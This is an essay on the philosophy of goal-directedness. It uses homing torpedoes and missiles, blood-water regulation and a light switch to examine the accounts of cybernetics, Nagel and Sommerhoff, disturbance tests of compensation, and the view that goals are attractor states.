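# Target-seeking as a test of goal-directedness, and whether goals are attractor states

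## The target-seeking torpedo and the claim that seeking defines a goal

Goal-directedness is the organisation of behaviour towards an outcome. A woodpecker hunting for grubs is goal-directed and a pendulum returning to rest is not, to use two examples from Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Most people sort such cases easily, but a homing torpedo is harder. It steers by signals from a ship, such as the noise of the propellers, so it turns when the ship turns and steers back if a current pushes it aside. Nobody supposes that the torpedo wants anything, but its path depends at each moment on where the ship is, much as a falcon's path depends on its prey. Does the torpedo have the goal of hitting the ship, or does it only behave as if it had one?

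In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow answered that the torpedo has a purpose of its own. (Teleology is the study of ends and goals.) Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their short essay to war work on an anti-aircraft predictor, which Wiener and Bigelow tried to build to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The predictor was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as narrowing the gap between a present state and an intended one. Engineers had long built devices that do this, such as the steam-engine governor. The essay was new in extending the analysis to animals and people, and it became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

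### How the 1943 paper classifies behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues begin by studying an object from outside, through its inputs and outputs alone. Inputs are external events that change the object in some way, and outputs are changes that the object produces in its surroundings. They distinguish this behaviouristic method from functional analysis, which examines internal structure, as an engineer does by opening the casing and tracing the wiring. Because the behaviouristic method ignores materials and mechanism, it applies in the same way to a torpedo and to a cat. They define behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings that an observer can detect from outside. This definition covers nearly everything, so they narrow it by a series of divisions.

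An object's behaviour is active when the object itself supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone is passive because all its energy comes from the throw. A soaring bird is also passive, because the energy it controls stays outside it. A torpedo is active because its own motor propels it.

Active behaviour is either purposeful or random. It is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. For the torpedo, the other object is the ship and the final condition is impact. The two are easy to confuse, so here "goal object" refers to the ship and "goal state" to the impact.

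Purposeful behaviour may or may not involve feedback. In the broad sense, feedback means that some of a machine's output returns to it as input, and in an amplifier the returning signal may simply add to the original one. That is positive feedback. The authors mean negative feedback, which works against error: the system compares a measurement with a reference value, and the difference between the two drives a change that makes the difference smaller. A room thermostat does this when it shuts off the heating above the set temperature and turns it on again below. A torpedo can do it with direction. Let *e* be the angle between its heading and the bearing of the ship, and suppose that the rudder turns the torpedo towards the ship at a rate proportional to *e*. While the bearing itself hardly changes, d*e*/d*t* = −*ke*, with *k* positive, and the error shrinks exponentially. If *k* is 0.5 per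 second, an error of 20 degrees falls to a little over 7 degrees in two seconds. Reverse the sign and the same machinery turns the torpedo further and further from the ship. (Real rudders respond late, and a badly damped machine can overshoot in widening swings and miss.)

The authors call behaviour "without feedback" if it gets no signals from the goal once it is under way. Their example is a snake striking at a frog. The strike is probably too fast for nerve impulses to travel from the retina to the muscles in time to correct it.

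Finally, feedback behaviour may be predictive. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse will be. The authors also distinguish orders of prediction. The cat's prediction is first-order because it extrapolates only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. The failed anti-aircraft predictor also required second-order prediction, for the paths of the shell and the aircraft.

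### Why the torpedo and not the clock

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" rejects the view that all machines are purposeful. Engineers build a roulette wheel so that its results have no direction. A clock is designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement is not directed towards any final condition. A gun may serve someone's purpose, but hitting the target is not intrinsic to its performance, since the same gun can fire at random. By contrast, the paper calls a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful", and notes that engineers had coined the word "servomechanism" for such machines.

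The clock shows that a designer's purpose differs from purposeful behaviour. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, explains why later writers in this tradition distinguish the two. A homing device that came together by accident would still home in on its target. A designer may also intend one thing and build another. Rosenblueth and Wiener observed in 1950 that a weapon could, against its maker's wishes, be organised in a way that directs it at innocent people. These writers also want to explain goals without presupposing them, and an intention is already directed at a goal.

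Saying that a clock does not "strive" towards a final condition does not explain what striving is. The gun causes more trouble. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" includes, among its examples of purposeful behaviour without feedback, a machine that someone has set to strike a luminous object although the machine is insensitive to light. The snake sees the frog before it strikes, but this machine never gets a signal from its target. Whoever set it did the aiming, as with the gun, and could have set it at random, so the argument against the gun seems to count against this machine too. The example is also hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because some signals from the goal must direct the behaviour at some time.

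More fundamentally, the definition leaves it unclear whether purpose depends on an interpreter. If behaviour is purposeful when it *may be interpreted* as directed to a goal, it seems that purpose does, and an ingenious interpreter could find a goal in almost anything. But if the torpedo is *intrinsically* purposeful, its purpose is a fact about the torpedo. The authors recognise the first difficulty, calling their definition relatively vague and "operationally largely meaningless", but they defend the concept by pointing to voluntary action. A person who decides to drink selects a purpose, carrying the glass to the mouth, and does not command particular muscles to contract by particular amounts. The authors say that this purpose is a physiological fact, not an arbitrary interpretation. They may be right, but it is not obvious that a study of inputs and outputs can establish what a person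 selects, and it is unclear how such a fact carries over to a torpedo.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" gives a firmer criterion by its end. It reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful reactions controlled by the error, which is the difference between the object's state at a given time and the final state. Whether an error controls a machine's behaviour is a factual matter. The most charitable reading is that an observer identifies the torpedo's purpose by interpretation, while feedback makes that purpose intrinsic. Even here, though, the paper describes the final state as the one "interpreted as the purpose".

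The same restriction removes the need for backward causation. The authors thought teleology had been discredited chiefly because people took it to require a cause that comes after its effect, as if the future explosion pulled the torpedo towards the ship. In the feedback account, each cause comes before its effect. The ship makes a noise, the torpedo registers an error, and the rudder moves a moment later. This explanation holds even if the torpedo never reaches the ship. They say that purposefulness, as they define it, is independent of causality, and that teleology in this sense is opposed to non-teleology and compatible with determinism, but they do not offer a new theory of causation.

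### From feedback to the system-property theory

Negative feedback is a way of controlling behaviour. Later writers wanted to describe the resulting behaviour in a way that would hold whatever the mechanism, and they settled on two features, plasticity and persistence. Plasticity is the capacity to reach the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. For example, a cat can get to its food bowl from any room in the house, through the door or round by the garden. Persistence is the capacity to stay on course by compensating for disturbances within some range. A disturbance is an influence that would take the system away from the outcome if nothing compensated for it. For example, a cyclist can lean into a crosswind to stay in the lane, but a strong enough gust will push any cyclist off the road.

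Three authors developed this approach. Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), wanted an account of goal-directedness that would apply equally to purposive people, organisms incapable of intentions and inanimate systems. R. B. Braithwaite developed a concept of plasticity in 1947, on which Kodaj still builds in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, and worked with patterns of behaviour in his 1953 book. Ernest Nagel gave the approach its standard form. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, recounts that Nagel took up the work of Sommerhoff and of Wiener's group in *The Structure of Science* (1961), and endorsed it because it extended the analysis beyond biology. Nagel's 1977 lectures compared the approach with two rivals, which Okasha (2022) describes in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. The intentional view ties goals to an agent's mental picture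 of what it wants, and Nagel thought this hopeless as an account of a tadpole developing into a frog. The program view, which he found in the biologist Ernst Mayr, ties goals to an evolved set of instructions. Nagel replied that the knee reflex follows a program but has no goal. On his own system-property view, a system is goal-directed because its parts are organised in a way that makes it plastic and persistent. He also required the controlling variables to be independent of one another, to exclude cases such as a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Suppes (1980), in his review of *Teleology Revisited*, pointed out that the analysis is attractive because it uses no specifically biological or teleological terms, so explanations of goal-directed processes are similar in structure to explanations in physics.

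### The argument and its weak point

Neither the 1943 paper nor its successors set out the central argument in quite this form, but it runs as follows.

1. To seek an outcome is to compensate for error, that is, to respond to the difference between one's present state and the outcome in ways that reduce the difference.
2. Target-seeking missiles compensate for error, and so do animals in pursuit of prey.
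3. A system needs nothing more than this in order to have a goal.
4. Therefore target-seeking missiles have goals in the same sense in which animals have them.

The first premise can pass as a definition of "seek". The second is a good observation, since Tugby's falcon and heat-seeking missile both change course when the target moves and both get round obstacles. Only the third is a problem. The missile and falcon share a pattern of behaviour, but it does not follow that having a goal consists in that pattern. Besides compensating for error, the falcon might have some other feature that makes it goal-directed. The philosopher Richard Taylor replied along these lines in 1950, arguing that purpose requires desire and belief.

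The third premise also gives only a sufficient condition for having a goal. Defining goals by seeking requires the converse too, that whatever has a goal compensates for error on the way to it. The striking snake in the 1943 paper is a counterexample, because it has a goal but does not correct its movement during the strike. One could reply that the snake compensates over a longer period, by striking again after a miss. That is plausible, but it makes the goal a property of the hunt rather than of the single strike.

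### Three claims about compensation

People who say that the torpedo "has a goal because it seeks" may mean any of three things, and they often use evidence for one to support another.

The weakest claim is that compensation is evidence that a system has a goal, and a clue to what the goal is. In *Teleology* (2024), Tugby describes a procedure in which investigators put the system in different situations and see whether its behaviour changes so as to reach some hypothesised outcome. If it does, they take this as "prima facie evidence" about the goal, which further tests may confirm. One can accept all of this without having a view on what goals are, because evidence of a goal need not be what the goal consists of.

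Nagel needs the much stronger constitutive claim that having a goal consists in the right kind of plastic and persistent organisation. If that is correct, there is no further fact for the behaviour to be evidence of. Okasha points out that Nagel moves from the evidential claim to the constitutive one without justifying the step. Nagel's objection to the program view was that nobody observes the program when judging a process to be goal-directed, so the judgement must rest on behaviour. But how people can tell that something is goal-directed is a separate question from what makes it so. Mayr could grant that biologists recognise goals by watching behaviour and still hold that a program makes the process goal-directed. He thought that negative feedback improves the precision of such a process but is not its essence. Okasha's point does not show that Mayr was right, but it does show that a successful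 test for goal-directedness is not enough to establish a theory of goals.

On the attractor view, a goal is a kind of attractor, which is a state or set of states that a system approaches from all nearby starting points and then stays in. For a marble released anywhere on the sides of a bowl, the attractor is the bottom. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, holds that a goal is a far-from-equilibrium attractor, meaning the system stays there only while energy or matter keeps flowing, as a flame does. He argues that this interpretation explains plasticity, persistence and negative feedback together. *Goal-directedness*, an earlier Principia Cybernetica Web entry that he wrote with Cliff Joslyn, makes the more guarded claim that a goal can be a set of acceptable states "similar to an attractor". It adds that a goal-directed system, unlike a marble, must work to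 reach those states. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, treat goals as transient attractors within an agent's sensorimotor activity.

The attractor claim does not follow from the other two. A biologist can use compensation as evidence without describing anything as a dynamical system, and a defender of Nagel can hold that goals consist in organised compensation while doubting that a system would stay in every goal state. Finding an attractor also does not settle whether a system has a goal, since almost everyone agrees that the marble has no goal even though it has an attractor.

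## Testing a homing device by disturbing it

Compensation may be only evidence of a goal, or it may be what having a goal consists in. In either case, an investigator has to find out whether a given system compensates, and this often requires disturbing the system rather than just watching it. On a calm day, a homing missile and an ordinary shell may both fly straight into a parked lorry, and nothing in the two flights shows that only the missile could have steered.

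To test a homing device, the investigator names a candidate outcome, introduces a disturbance that would prevent it, and compares the result with what happens to an object that cannot correct itself.

Naming the outcome includes setting a tolerance. If the outcome is "hitting the lorry", the investigator should decide before the trial whether passing two metres to one side counts. An investigator who sets the standard afterwards can count almost any result as a success.

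Under Tugby's definition, a gust of wind is a disturbance only if it would prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate. Whether a gust qualifies therefore depends on the system, the moment and the outcome. The investigator can identify a disturbance only by knowing what would have happened if the system had done nothing, so the test needs a comparison. The best comparison is usually the same device with its fins locked, because a different object may also differ in weight or shape and so respond differently to the gust for reasons unrelated to control.

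### The missile's predicted miss

Engineers often steer homing missiles by a rule called proportional navigation. Sailors have long known that if another ship gets nearer while its bearing stays the same, the two ships will collide, and that if its bearing drifts, they will pass each other. A seeker in the missile's nose measures how fast the target's bearing is drifting, and the missile turns *N* times as fast, where *N* is a fixed number, usually between 3 and 5. If the target moves at a constant speed in a straight line, this rule sends the missile to where the target is going to be, whereas a missile that always pointed straight at the target would end up chasing it from behind.

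Let *z* be the predicted miss, the distance by which the missile would pass the target if it stopped steering now. Let *t* be the time left before it reaches the target. If the angles are small and the missile responds without delay, the rule gives it a sideways acceleration of *Nz*/*t*².

An acceleration *a* that lasts for a short time Δ changes the missile's sideways speed by *a*Δ. The missile carries this extra speed for the *t* seconds that remain, so the final miss changes by *at*Δ. Substituting *Nz*/*t*² for *a* shows that the predicted miss shrinks at a rate of *Nz*/*t*. In symbols, with *s* for the time already elapsed,

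d*z*/d*s* = −*Nz*/*t*.

Since *t* falls by one second whenever *s* rises by one, the solution is *z* = *z*₀(*t*/*t*₀)^*N*, where *z*₀ is the predicted miss when *t*₀ seconds remain. So *z* shrinks as the *N*th power of the time left. The table gives figures for *N* = 3 and a predicted miss of 100 m with ten seconds to go, and for an unguided shell that starts with the same error.

| Time left | Missile's predicted miss | Missile's sideways acceleration | Shell's predicted miss |
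|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 100 m | 3 m/s² | 100 m |
| 5 s | 12.5 m | 1.5 m/s² | 100 m |
| 2 s | 0.8 m | 0.6 m/s² | 100 m |
| 1 s | 0.1 m | 0.3 m/s² | 100 m |

Each time the remaining time halves, the missile's predicted miss falls to an eighth. The shell's predicted miss stays at 100 m because *z* measures where an object would end up if it made no further course corrections, and the shell makes none. *z* therefore already includes the comparison with an uncontrolled object.

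The starting error can vary too. If a missile's predicted miss starts at 200 m, or at 100 m on the other side, it still ends at zero. This is the simplest form of plasticity. It does not show persistence, because nothing has interfered with the missile on the way.

### The range of the missile's persistence

Suppose the target swerves with one second remaining, then flies steadily again, and the swerve adds 50 m to the predicted miss. The rule now requires a sideways acceleration of 3 × 50/1², or 150 m/s², which is about 15 times the acceleration of gravity. If the missile can manage only 5 times gravity, or about 49 m/s², then turning as hard as it can for the whole second moves it ½ × 49 × 1² = 24.5 m to the side, and it misses by about 25 m.

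The missile hits if the same swerve happens with two seconds left. The rule requires an acceleration of 37.5 m/s² at first and less after that, so the missile never reaches its limit. With *t* seconds left, it can remove at most about 24.5*t*² metres of predicted miss, which is 24.5 m with one second left, 98 m with two, and more than 600 m with five.

Persistence therefore always has a range, and a claim that a device persists is incomplete without it. "The missile persists in homing on its target" is short for something like "the missile compensates for sideways disturbances of up to 24.5*t*² metres". Even that gives only one limit. A real missile can also run out of fuel or lose sight of the target behind a hill, and its delay in responding makes late corrections less effective than the formula predicts.

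The 25 m miss is not evidence that the missile was failing to home. With locked fins it would have missed by 50 m, so it removed about half of the disturbance before time ran out. An investigator who records only hits and misses throws this information away. The tolerance matters here as well, since a warhead that destroys anything within 30 m would make the same flight a success. (A system that never succeeds at all raises a harder problem. Judging it seems to require claims about what it would have done in other conditions, and such claims face counterexamples of their own.)

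### How Braithwaite, Sommerhoff and Nagel define what the test measures

According to Wesley Salmon's *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, Braithwaite was interested in goal-directed behaviour without conscious intent, such as that of rats in mazes and homing torpedoes. He identified two features of such behaviour. The first is plasticity, the capacity to reach a goal in more than one way. The second is variancy, the capacity to reach it under a range of conditions. A torpedo has variancy because it can find its ship "within limits" whatever evasive action the ship takes and whatever the weather or the state of the sea.

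Once a system and its starting state are fixed, the conditions around the system determine what happens next. The variancy for a given type of outcome is the set of all those conditions under which the chain of events ends in that outcome. In the missile example, the starting state is a predicted miss of 100 m with ten seconds left, the outcome is passing within one metre of the target, and the conditions are the size and timing of a single swerve. The variancy is roughly the set of swerves smaller than 24.5*t*² metres.

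The unguided shell also has a variancy. If it starts 100 m off, it will still hit if the target swerves between 99 and 101 m in the right direction. So the missile and the shell differ in the extent of their variancy, and Braithwaite's definition makes that difference exact.

But the definition counts every condition under which the outcome comes about, whatever the reason. A very heavy, well-aimed cannonball would hit its target in still air, in a breeze and in a strong wind, because wind hardly moves it. Its variancy with respect to wind is large, even though it does not compensate for the wind. So a large variancy, though expected of a system that compensates, is not enough to show that a system does.

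Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* has a definition that excludes the cannonball. Its central notion, directive correlation, relates an earlier event *C*, the circumstances *E* that the system later meets, the system's response *R*, and the outcome *G*. The response is directively correlated with the circumstances, with respect to *G*, if two conditions hold. First, *C* could have taken any of a range of values, and changing it would have changed both *E* and *R*. Second, every pair of *E* and *R* that arises this way leads to *G*, while mismatched pairs do not. Sommerhoff called *C* the "coenetic variable", from the Greek for "common", because it is a common cause of the circumstances and the response.

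In the missile's case, *C* is the target's swerve with two seconds left, *E* is the distance by which the swerve shifts the point of impact, and *R* is the sideways correction the missile makes before it arrives. A 25 m swerve produces a 25 m correction, a 50 m swerve produces a 50 m correction, and both end in a hit. If a 25 m swerve were combined with the correction for a 50 m one, the missile would pass 25 m to the far side. The missile hits only when the shift and the correction match, and the swerve makes them match. The cannonball fails the definition because its response is the same whatever the wind does, and the missile with locked fins fails for the same reason.

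Sommerhoff's definition also shows why the range of swerves matters. With one second left, swerves of up to 24.5 m still produce matching corrections. For larger swerves, the correction stays at 24.5 m and the correlation breaks down. Ross Ashby, an early cyberneticist, restated the definition in other terms. *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)*, an index page for his journal, lists a set theory version from 1958 and another way of writing it from 1959. Set theory suits the definition, which essentially describes a set of matched pairs.

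Nagel's definition in *The Structure of Science* treats the state of a system as the combined states of its parts. Suppose the system is in some condition *G*. Nagel calls a change in one part a primary variation if it would take the system out of *G* while the other parts stayed as they were. The system is "directively organised" with respect to *G* if, whenever a primary variation within some range occurs, the other parts change so that the system stays in *G* or heads back to it. Nagel adds a variable for the surroundings so that changes outside the system can also count.

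Two variables are enough to describe the missile here: its sideways distance from the target, *y*, and its sideways speed relative to the target, *v*. If it stops steering with time *t* left before it arrives, it will drift a further *vt* to the side, so its predicted miss is *y* + *vt*. Let *G* be the condition of being on a collision course, where *y* + *vt* is zero. With two seconds left, the missile is in *G* because the target is directly ahead and its sideways speed is zero. Then something shifts it 50 m to one side. This is a primary variation, because with *v* still at zero the missile would now miss by 50 m. The missile compensates by changing *v*. One second later it is still 34 m to the side but is moving back at 28 m/s, so its predicted miss has fallen to about 6 m.

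In this version, *G* is being on course rather than the impact itself, because Nagel's definition needs a condition that the system can leave and return to, and an impact happens only once. Principia Cybernetica Web treats pursuit in the same way. If the goal is to keep a certain distance from a moving target, suppressing deviations from it requires constant movement. A heat-seeking missile, for example, keeps moving while it holds its error steady at zero.

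Nagel and Braithwaite use "plasticity" differently. Nagel's plasticity covers reaching an outcome from different initial positions, which is close to Braithwaite's variancy. Braithwaite's plasticity, as Salmon describes it, includes trying a second route when the first fails, which Nagel would count as persistence. It is safer to check what each author requires of a system than to rely on the terms.

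For Nagel, directive organisation comes in degrees, because a system may compensate for a wider or narrower range of primary variations. That is surely right, but the degrees do not always form a single scale. Suppose one missile can turn at 5 times gravity but cannot track a target through fog, and another can track a target through fog but turns at only 3 times gravity. Each copes with disturbances that defeat the other. It makes no sense to ask which is more directively organised unless someone decides how to weigh coping with fog against coping with sharp turns.

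### Keeping a state: water in the blood

Salmon notes that philosophers have worked with two models of goal-directed behaviour. In one, a system reaches a target, as a torpedo does. In the other, it regulates itself, as a thermostat does. Nagel was mostly concerned with physiology, and his favourite cases were of self-regulation. One of them is the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. (The figure suits the plasma better than whole blood, but nothing depends on it.)

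As Bedau describes the example, the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. When the animal drinks, the concentration of water begins to rise, and the two rates change to bring it down. When the animal sweats, they change in the opposite direction. As long as nothing breaks down, the concentration hovers near 90 per cent.

Nagel's definition fits this case more easily than it fits the missile. *G* is a concentration close to 90 per cent. The parts are the kidneys and the muscles, and their states are the rates at which they remove and release water. Drinking is a change in the surroundings that would take the blood out of *G* if both rates stayed the same, but they do not, so the blood remains in *G* or leaves it only briefly. In Sommerhoff's terms, the drink is the common cause, the extra water is the circumstance, and the change in the kidneys' rate is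 the response.

Bedau describes plasticity and persistence in terms of forces, where a "force" can be anything that pushes the concentration up or down. Deflecting forces take a system away from its goal state, and restoring forces bring it back. The system is plastic if the restoring forces can come in various strengths and from various directions. It is persistent if, within limits, they come to balance the deflecting forces. On this account, it is enough for a system to oscillate around its goal state or approach it ever more closely. The account needs this allowance because no animal's blood stays at exactly 90 per cent for long, and the missile's predicted miss reaches zero only at the last instant.

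To apply the disturbance test here, an investigator gives an animal a drink and measures the concentration of water in its blood. A sealed bag containing five litres of fluid, 90 per cent of it water, serves as a comparison. Adding half a litre of water to the bag raises the proportion to 90.9 per cent. An investigator whose instrument reads only to the nearest two percentage points would see no change in the bag or in the animal, and so could not tell from the animal's steady readings whether its kidneys had done anything. To interpret a steady concentration, the investigator has to know how far it would have moved without the kidneys.

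We can't briefly disable a healthy animal's kidneys as we could lock a missile's fins, but kidney failure allows a similar comparison. Patients whose kidneys have failed keep most of the water they drink until dialysis removes it. Healthy kidneys also regulate the body's water only within a range, and drinking water much faster than they can excrete it dilutes the blood, sometimes fatally.

Wallenmaier (1973), in *An Explication of the Physiological Concept of Function*, turned this kind of comparison into a measure. He used "variety", a quantity that increases with the number of ways something can vary and has much the same mathematics as information. He called the store that a system regulates the "pool", which here is the blood. A controller's efficiency is the variety that passes from the disturbance through the controller to the pool, divided by the variety that would pass from the disturbance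 to the pool without a controller. If the kidneys responded to every difference in drinking with a matching difference in what they removed, the two quantities would be equal and the efficiency would be 1.

Wallenmaier then multiplied the efficiency by the variety that reaches the controller from the disturbance. This is sensible, because a controller that only ever meets the same disturbance at the same strength then gets little or no credit for self-regulation, however well it copes. The measure combines how well a system compensates with how much it has had to compensate for. When Nagel talks of degrees, he doesn't separate the two or say how to weigh them.

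### How the test misleads

The most common mistake is probably to try too few kinds of disturbance. Many torpedoes of the two world wars could not detect a ship, but they had a gyroscope that held them on a set course. If a wave knocked a torpedo's nose aside, the rudder brought it back. Suppose an investigator fires several of these torpedoes at an anchored ship, knocks each one's nose aside, and sees every one hit. The investigator might well conclude that they were homing on the ship, when they were only holding their heading. Moving the ship after firing would have shown this, since the torpedoes would have gone through the place where the ship used to be.

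Trying many disturbances of the same kind does not help much. A hundred more knocks to the nose would have made the investigator much more confident in the same wrong conclusion. Success at one strength also does not show what happens at another. An investigator who tests the missile only with 10 m swerves, always with five seconds left, will see it hit every time and learn nothing about its limit of 5 times gravity.

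Another mistake is to use disturbances that could not change the outcome. If passing within a metre counts as a hit, a half-metre swerve does not test a missile that is already on course, because it would have hit even with its fins locked. Similarly, if an experimenter blocks a maze passage that the rat never uses, the rat reaches its food just as it would have anyway. To learn something, the experimenter has to block the passage that the rat was going to take.

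One way to catch this mistake is to record the system's actions as well as the results. Powers (1989) argued in *Living Control Systems* that organisms can produce the same result repeatedly, such as a web or a dam, only by continually adjusting their actions to compensate for disturbances. He also devised a test for finding out which variable a system controls. If the result stays the same while the actions vary to suit the conditions, the system is probably compensating. If both stay the same, it is likely that either the supposed disturbance was never a threat or the system, like the cannonball, would have got there regardless.

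A third mistake is to confuse a fixed routine with control. Suppose someone records every movement of the missile's fins during the flight in the table, and plays the recording back in a second missile that has no seeker. In the same conditions, the two flights are identical. Both missiles have a predicted miss of 12.5 m after five seconds and 0.1 m with one second left, and both hit. Watching undisturbed flights therefore can't tell them apart. If the target swerves by 10 m when five seconds remain, both predicted misses rise to 22.5 m. The first missile reduces its predicted miss to about 0.2 m by the last second and hits, while the second corrects only the original 12.5 m and misses by 10 m.

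This case is easy because the routine works in only one set of conditions, while other routines work in many. During the Second World War, German submarines fired torpedoes that ran straight for a set distance and then went back and forth through a convoy in a preset pattern. Such a torpedo could hit ships in many positions, including a ship that had changed course, without receiving a signal from any ship. In Braithwaite's terms, it had considerable variancy. Sommerhoff's definition handles this case better, because the torpedo's turns would have been the same wherever the ships had gone. An investigator could establish this by comparing the torpedo's tracks after the ships had turned in different directions, even if it hit a ship each time.

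Living things can also run through a sequence that merely happens to end well, so it helps to look at when the activity stops. The Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* reproduces a passage in which the biologist E. S. Russell quotes the physiologist Charles Sherrington on how a severed nerve fibre grows back. The fibre grows past obstacles for weeks or months until it reaches the wasted muscle, connects with it, and abruptly stops. Russell considered this an excellent case of persistent directive action. The stopping is good evidence, but a fibre that always grew for ten weeks and then stopped would look the same if the muscle happened to be ten weeks' growth away. Varying the distance would test for this. If growth lasts longer when the gap is wider, and ends on contact each time, a fixed timetable cannot be what stops it.

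The result of the test can depend on which outcome the investigator names in the first step. Nagel's example of a program without a goal is the knee reflex, in which a doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap and the foot swings forward. According to Suppes, Nagel's reason was that the reflex lacks persistence. The reflex does fail the test if the named outcome is the swing of the foot, because the leg does not kick in another way when someone holds the shin still. But the tap works by stretching the thigh muscle, and physiologists commonly describe the reflex as part of a feedback loop that resists changes in the muscle's length. If the investigator had named a steady muscle length as the outcome and stretched the muscle by different amounts, the reflex might have passed.

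## Describing goals as attractors

A disturbance test shows which disturbances a system overcame and which it did not. Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time, can describe all such results together. If a goal is an attractor, as Heylighen holds, an investigator can also identify the goal from this description.

### States, attractors and basins

The state of a system is a list of numbers that describes its current condition, and its state space is the set of all the states it could be in. A rule of the form d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) gives the rate at which the state *x* changes. The function *f* depends only on the state, so a system in a given state always changes in the same way, regardless of the time or how it got there.

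Take a light switch. Let *x* be the position of the lever, with −1 for off, 1 for on and 0 for the middle, and suppose that d*x*/d*t* = *x* − *x*³. (A real lever also has momentum, which this rule ignores.)

| Position *x* | Rate d*x*/d*t* | What the lever does | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 1.875 | springs back to off | 0.39 |
| −1 | 0 | stays at off | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.375 | moves to off | 0.14 |
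| 0 | 0 | stays in the middle | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | moves to on | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0 | stays at on | 0 |
| 1.5 | −1.875 | springs back to on | 0.39 |

The positions −1, 0 and 1 are fixed points, which means that a lever that starts at one of them stays there. A lever that starts slightly away from 1 moves back to 1, but one that starts slightly away from 0 moves further from 0.

An attractor is a set of states that meets three conditions. A system that starts in the set stays in it. A system that starts near enough to the set approaches it over time. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions. The basin of attraction is the set of all starting points from which the system approaches the attractor. The switch has two attractors, on and off. The basin of "on" is every position above 0, the basin of "off" is every position below 0, and the boundary is 0. If the lever is at 1 and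 someone pushes it back by 0.9, it returns from 0.1, reaching about 0.26 after one unit of time, 0.60 after two and 0.90 after three. A push of 1.1 takes it across the boundary, and it goes to off.

*Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen, 2021) defines an attractor more loosely, as a region the system can enter but not leave. By that definition, the positions from 0.5 to 2 together form an attractor of the switch. Strictly speaking, the point 1 is not an attractor, because a lever that obeys the rule gets ever closer to 1 without reaching it. This difference matters if the attractor is supposed to be the goal.

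An attractor can also be a loop. A clock's pendulum never settles, but if someone brushes against it, the width of its swing gradually returns to normal. Its attractor is a limit cycle, a closed loop of states that the system repeats. The clock may stay a fraction of a second fast permanently, because the disturbance can leave the pendulum further along the loop than it would otherwise have been.

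The last column of the table gives a Lyapunov function, which is a quantity that falls along every path until the system comes to rest. Here it is *V* = (1 − *x*²)²/4, and its rate of change is d*V*/d*t* = −(*x* − *x*³)², which is negative everywhere except at the fixed points. *V* is like height in a landscape with two valleys and a ridge between them. Mathematicians can use such a function to prove that a system approaches an attractor without solving the system's equation.

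*Bayesian Analogical Cybernetics* (2019) identifies the goals of organisms with equilibria in state space, to which the organisms return after perturbations. According to *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014), however, the only true equilibrium state for a living organism is death. These claims are compatible because the first uses "equilibrium" to mean a fixed point, and the second uses it to mean thermodynamic equilibrium, in which nothing flows. Suppose a bath has the tap running and the plug out, so that 10 litres flow in and a fifth of the water drains away each minute. The volume settles at 50 litres, where the two flows match. This is a fixed point and an attractor, but it is far from thermodynamic equilibrium, since the bath empties once someone turns off the tap.

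### Do the marks of goal-directedness follow?

Heylighen holds that far-from-equilibrium attractors explain equifinality (reaching the same end from different beginnings) and concerted action (several parts working together towards one outcome), as well as plasticity, persistence and negative feedback. If this is right, attractors provide a single explanation for features that earlier writers had mostly just listed.

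Equifinality follows from the definition for all starting points in one basin, since they all lead to the same attractor. But the different paths need not be at the same point on the attractor at the same time. For example, two pendulum clocks that start differently settle into the same cycle but may never tick together.

Persistence follows for disturbances that move the system and then stop. Such a disturbance only gives the system a new starting point, and the system comes back if that point is in the same basin, a restriction Heylighen states himself. A lasting disturbance, however, changes *f*. Suppose a spring pulls the lever steadily towards off, so that d*x*/d*t* = *x* − *x*³ − *h*. If *h* is 0.2, the resting position for "on" shifts from 1 to about 0.88, and the basin boundary shifts from 0 to about 0.21. If *h* is 0.4, "on" is no longer an attractor, and the lever goes to off from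 any starting position. We cannot work out from the original basin alone how strong a steady pull the system can withstand.

*The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, from Heylighen's own research group in Brussels, CLEA, counts a system as effectively goal-directed only if it is resilient, and holds that a large basin provides enough plasticity, persistence and concerted action. It excludes convection cells, the circular flows that form in a liquid heated from below, because a small reduction in the temperature difference may destroy them. Excluding them seems reasonable, but the size of the basin can't be the reason, because turning down the heat changes the rule by which the liquid moves, and a large basin protects only against displacements while the rule stays the same.

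Plasticity raises the same difficulty. Reaching a goal from different starting points is just equifinality, but a plastic system can also take another route when something blocks the first. Shutting the door between the hall and the kitchen doesn't move a cat that is in the hall, but it changes where the cat can go next. We could treat the door as part of the state, so that "cat in hall, door shut" is another starting point. The cat is then plastic if this state also belongs to the basin of being at its food bowl. We would have to find that out about the cat, because it doesn't follow from there being an attractor.

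The existence of an attractor does not imply that a system's parts act in concert, at least if that involves coordination. Suppose two houses in different towns have thermostats, one set to 20 degrees and the other to 18. Treated as one system, the houses have a joint attractor, to which both temperatures return after a disturbance, but neither heating system does anything because of the other. Showing that parts act in concert requires showing that one part's response depends on what happens to another, as Sommerhoff and Nagel required.

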